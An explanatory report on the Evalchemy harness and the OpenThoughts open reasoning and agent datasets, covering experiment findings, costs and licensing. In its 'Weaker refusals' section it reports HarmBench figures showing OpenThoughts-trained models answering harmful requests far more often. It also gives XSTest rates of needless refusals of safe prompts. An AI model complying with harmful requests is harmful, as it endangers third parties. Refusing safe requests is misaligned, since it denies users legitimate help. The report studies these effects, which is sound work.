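Evalchemy is better than most harnesses at showing how noisy its scores are. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 harnesses and found that only 22.8% quantified uncertainty. They also sorted 16,560 problem reports and feature requests from users, of which 41.4% arose where a harness connects to outside models, datasets and judges, and only 8.3% concerned scoring errors. That supports the Evalchemy developers' decision to concentrate on installation and model connections. But a log helps readers only if the team running the tests publishes it, or at least the settings. Guha and colleagues published their settings: a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 32,768 tokens and the number of runs for each test.

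### Users and upkeep

The clearest example of outside use is Marin, an open project for developing language models. Its 2026 evaluation launcher starts a model once and then runs any mix of Evalchemy benchmarks and agent tests on it. Marin made this change recently; in May 2026, its *Evaluation Overview* still described a modified copy of EleutherAI's harness. The new launcher's programming suite can't run because Marin's installation lacks the software that two of Evalchemy's code benchmarks need. MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models, also offered Evalchemy as one of four evaluation options in August 2026.

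Maintenance has been uneven. The repository opened on 15 November 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no code changes between 27 June and 1 September 2025. In January 2026, hjenryin pointed out that Evalchemy still didn't work with version 0.4.8 or later of EleutherAI's harness and proposed a fix. Negin Raoof, one of Evalchemy's lead authors, asked for comparison runs the same day, but the proposal was still open in February. Work had picked up by late May, when the mlfoundations repository had a two-week-old commit and six proposed changes in 30 days. It had 574 stars, about a third as many as Curator.

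Evalchemy has no numbered releases on PyPI, so two teams that install it a few months apart may get different code. Marin avoids this by pinning the exact version it uses. The EleutherAI harness that Evalchemy is built on has also improved. *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) came out on 11 May, and since July 2025 the harness has been able to remove reasoning traces before it scores an answer. A team that needs only a few standard reasoning tests now has less reason to add Evalchemy.

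A newer alternative is olmo-eval, which Ai2 released on 12 June 2026 for teams that test a model repeatedly while they build it. It gives each score a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a team can reliably tell from noise. It also compares two versions of a model question by question. This shows whether two versions that both score 50% on AIME solved the same 15 questions or completely different ones, which the average can't show.

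### Long tasks

Ai2 also built olmo-eval to test agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evalchemy's reasoning benchmarks score a model's reply to a question. A developer could write an agent's whole loop inside `eval_instruct`, but would have to supply the tools and a safe place to run them. Marin uses a separate program for such tests, Harbor, which runs the agent in an isolated container on tasks such as fixing a bug in a real code repository.

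A model's score on single questions may be a poor guide to how it handles such jobs. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores were almost the same. According to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, they differed instead in how they behaved in use, including on long agent tasks.

Agent tests also have settings that question-and-answer tests lack. The most important is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what information it receives at each step. On one benchmark in Batzner and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, but one was cheaper and faster. On another benchmark, changing the scaffold substantially raised one Claude model's accuracy and lowered another's.

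## The case for open tooling and how it has held up

The argument for tools like Curator and Evalchemy starts with what AI developers don't disclose. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek's V4 model as an example. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper with more than 50 pages on the architecture and training, but described the training data in only two paragraphs.

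An outsider can run such a model but can't find out which part of the recipe made it good. To test whether wrong answers in the training data do harm, for example, they would need the original data, the code that produced it and a common test for models trained with and without those answers.

Cost is another reason for open tooling. Guha and colleagues point out that many researchers can't afford to try different recipes, so they rely on existing heuristics and intuition. A large project can run the experiments once and publish the failures along with the successes. The OpenThoughts page on Hugging Face held over 5,000 datasets when Ryan Marten showed it in a talk (AI Engineer, 2025).

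Dimakis himself has said little about tooling. His homepage announcement of DataComp-LM, which released data, training code and evaluations together, fits the argument but doesn't state it. The complaint about proprietary datasets comes from papers he co-wrote with dozens of others, and the company made the promise to "democratize access" to curation tools. Sathiamoorthy, the chief executive, made a related case himself in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Data and Environment Curation for Post-training LLMs* (2026). He argued that whoever curates data should also train models on it, because a dataset that looks useful to its creator may not improve the model.

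### What a thousand experiments found

OpenThoughts is the best test of the case for open tooling, since the team used both tools and published the results. Its roughly 1,000 experiments all used the same small student model and the same eight benchmarks. They covered 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The team then varied how it mixed the sources, filtered the questions, sampled and filtered the answers, and chose a teacher model.

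Students trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 38.8, compared with 21.6 for the worst. A mix of the two best sources averaged 41.3, and a mix of sixteen averaged 36.4. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. But the sixteen included sources that had already done worse on their own, so the experiment doesn't test whether sixteen equally good sources would beat two.

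The most surprising result was that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Students averaged 44.2 with QwQ as the programming teacher and 42.3 with R1. For mathematics, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. Guha and colleagues describe QwQ as the weaker model, and it scores 22 points below R1 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But it scores 13 points above R1 on one set of programming problems, and their overall scores on the twelve benchmarks are close, at 64.2 and 65.3. The result doesn't show that weak models teach well, but it is a good reason to test several teachers.

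A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced students that scored 0.5 on programming. Phi often leaves out the tags that should surround its code, and Evalchemy marks such answers wrong. The students probably learned to omit the tags too, so this comparison may reflect formatting more than the quality of the teaching.

No method of filtering answers clearly beat keeping all of them, but the unfiltered dataset had 63,200 examples and the filtered ones had 31,600. Deleting half of the answers at random is a fairer baseline. In mathematics, random deletion averaged 41.6 and checking answers with a GPT model averaged 40.0, so checking still didn't help.

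Verifying answers may help larger students, however. The team had verified most of the answers in the first OpenThoughts dataset, and later trained models on an unverified version. Without verification, the 7B student scored higher (45.0 against 41.9) but the 32B student scored lower (62.1 against 64.5). The thousand experiments all used a 7B student, so they don't show that a team training a larger model can drop its answer checks.

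In June 2025 the team reported the model that came out of these choices, OpenThinker3-7B. Its scores on the four benchmarks that the team had kept aside were:

| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 42.7 | 25.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 34.5 | 16.3 |
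| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 10.2 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the recipe works on questions it wasn't tuned for. The last row, a test of specialist knowledge, shows no benefit. Across all twelve benchmarks, OpenThinker3-7B led DeepSeek's model by 12.4 points, but it led NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, the next-best model with open data, by only 2.1.

Better choices explain only part of the 15.3-point lead on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's model started from a different Alibaba model and trained on 800,000 examples instead of 1.2 million. DeepSeek couldn't have used QwQ-32B as a teacher, because Alibaba released it two months after DeepSeek's model came out.

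Some models with high scores also had odd weaknesses. Guha and colleagues tested several distilled models on short puzzles, each written in different versions that share the same underlying solution. OpenThinker-32B was almost always right on two versions of one puzzle and almost always wrong on a third. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent.

A smaller experiment on legal texts may be more useful to outsiders. It tested how well models could label US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 got 73.9% right, and a small Qwen model got 27.1%. The team had R1 label 2,000 opinions five times each and kept only the reasoning that led to the majority label. After training on that reasoning, the small model reached 81.9%, eight points above R1, without using any expert labels. When the team used expert labels to check R1's answers, it reached 82.8%. This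 is the kind of specialised model that the company promised on its early website that developers could build.

Other groups have used the data too. In its 2026 funding announcement, Bespoke Labs reports hundreds of thousands of downloads, says more than 100 researchers have trained models on the data, and mentions work at Meta, Amazon and Ai2. The paper, by Guha and colleagues, also got an oral presentation at ICLR, which put it in the top 1.8%.

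### From reasoning to agents

Results from June 2025 are old for this field, and the project has since turned to agents. In December 2025 it released a model that works through tasks on a computer's command line. OpenThoughts' model card, *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, describes supervised fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B followed by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

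Most of the gain came from the first stage. OpenThoughts (2025) reported that this stage used about 15,000 recordings of a stronger agent at work, and that switching the teacher to GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, almost doubled the student's score. Reinforcement learning added only about two points on the project's own test and one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

By June 2026, the team had run more than 100 further experiments on agent data (Raoof et al.). They compared 95 task sources and again found that the source mattered more than any other choice. This time, mixing two to eight sources worked better than using only the best one, which had made the student model good at fixing bugs but poor at other command-line work. The final 32B model, trained on 100,000 examples, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the previous best model with open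 data, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples.

That makes it the best open-data model with up to 32 billion parameters among those built on Qwen3 or earlier. Other researchers already start from Qwen3.5. It completes 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks. Open data has helped outsiders improve small models, but not enough to match the leading labs. In the June 2025 tests, OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3, compared with 69.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

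The two tools are less prominent in the agent work. Raoof and colleagues mention Evalchemy once in their main text and don't mention Curator, although Bespoke Labs says Curator helped curate the data. The project runs its agents with Harbor. The team still changed one step of the recipe at a time and published the data, but it replaced some of the software.

### Teachers, supercomputers and licences

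One objection is that an open dataset still depends on closed ones. Alibaba hasn't published the data behind QwQ-32B, so no outsider can work out why its outputs make better training data than R1's. The team tried to avoid relying on a teacher model by searching a large collection of web text for long reasoning traces, but the closest matches looked nothing like a reasoning model's working.

The dependence is narrower than it may seem, though. When the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, its AIME 2025 score rose from 0.3 to 30.3. The same examples raised Qwen2.5's score from 8.0 to 41.0. The data therefore does more than bring out abilities that Alibaba had already trained into Qwen2.5.

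Computing power is a bigger obstacle, and few university groups could repeat the work even with all the code. Generating the final 1.2 million answers took 22,000 GPU-hours, and a single training run took another 25,000, or about two days on 512 GPUs. Supercomputing centres in Germany, Italy and Texas supported the work. Before that, each small experimental dataset cost about $300 in DeepSeek fees, so a thousand would cost $300,000 if each needed new answers.

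They don't have to repeat all of it. Evaluating the finished model takes 32 GPU-hours. In the agent project, training on one experimental dataset took 160 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on eight GPUs, so a small laboratory could challenge a single finding. It would still have to trust the project on most of the others. Most large-scale science works this way, but it falls short of the full reproducibility that "open" suggests.

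Some commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The OpenThoughts team mostly avoided this problem by choosing teachers with permissive licences (MIT for R1 and Apache 2.0 for QwQ). That choice doesn't seem to have hurt its results much. Student models trained on R1's outputs for a set of 1,000 questions scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, while those trained on outputs from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 40.0. Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues tried in the agent experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model but the worst teacher, possibly because OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning.

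The licensing of the questions in OpenThoughts3 is harder to defend than that of the answers. For one of the dataset's two science sources, GPT-4o-mini extracted organic chemistry questions from textbooks and similar documents. Guha and colleagues list the licences of these books, and more than a dozen are marked all rights reserved. Anyone can download the dataset, but a company building a product on it should ask a lawyer about those questions and about OpenAI's terms.

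### Weaker refusals

Training on OpenThoughts data also made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Guha and colleagues measured this with HarmBench, using 400 prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and disinformation. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got the worst grade. They also measured how often models refuse needlessly, using 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are safe.

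| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | OpenThinker-7B | OpenThinker2-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 55.5% |
| Needless refusals (XSTest) | 4.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for all three OpenThinkers, gave the worst kind of reply to 58 of the 400 prompts, and OpenThinker3-7B did so for 222. OpenThinker3-7B also refused slightly more of the safe prompts, so its refusals didn't fall across the board.

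These figures contradict an earlier statement from Bespoke Labs. Its February 2025 post *OpenThinker is a decensored reasoning model* reported that the company's models answered political questions more directly than Qwen's or DeepSeek's models and still seemed to refuse harmful questions. The first OpenThinker-7B, which was already out by then, later proved to have more than twice Qwen's harmfulness rate.

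Open data may not be to blame, since DeepSeek's distilled model also did badly and its training data is private. Earlier research also found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, whether or not the data is public. Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-7B without any safety examples and recommend adding some in future, which anyone can do because the dataset is public. But they didn't test whether this would work, and they didn't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of leaving out safety data.

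Publishing the dataset also spreads the problem, since any team that trains a model on it may weaken that model's refusals without noticing, because the eight benchmarks that guided the recipe contain no harmful requests. An easy remedy would be to add a test like HarmBench to the standard set, so that each experiment has a safety score next to its mathematics score. In the main text of the 2026 agent paper, Raoof and colleagues advise users to isolate and supervise their agents but give no refusal results.

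### The turn to environments

Bespoke Labs began by promising to "democratize access" to its tools. In July 2026, when it announced its $40 million, the company called the RL environment "the only important component that is not going to be democratized". It argued that computing power is plentiful, training software is becoming a commodity and base models improve on a predictable schedule, which leaves environments as the scarce part. The company builds these environments for frontier labs and large businesses.

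The company cited OpenThoughts, Terminal-Bench (to which it is a core contributor), and GEPA (a method for improving prompts automatically) as evidence of its work so far. It did not name Curator or Evalchemy.

The company sees no conflict here. It cites the three projects as proof that it works openly with other researchers, and paying customers can fund more of that research. It also hasn't dropped Curator. According to AI Engineer, the library gained connections to two outside training services, Tinker and Fireworks, in March and June 2026. The remark about democratisation can also be read as a market forecast, which investors want from a funding announcement, rather than a plan to keep things closed.

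A sceptic would reply that the open projects built the reputation the company now makes money from. In his 2026 talk, Sathiamoorthy counted environments as a form of training data. By that definition, the company now produces training data for the labs whose closed data it once complained about, and most of what it produces will presumably stay private.

Work by the company's own collaborators is some evidence against the forecast, because it shows that at least simple environments can be public and useful. Raoof and colleagues, who include Dimakis, published a set of reinforcement-learning tasks based on programming-contest problems. The tasks take few resources to run because they all use the same software setup. Training on them raised the average score of an 8B model, which had already had some fine-tuning, from 15.1 to 21.7 on three agent benchmarks.

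But their solutions are only about 20 lines long. Bespoke Labs wants to simulate whole companies, with Slack messages, emails, work tickets and other agents, and these simulations cost far more to build. The company earns more if such environments stay scarce, so it has less reason to give them away than it had to give away reasoning data.
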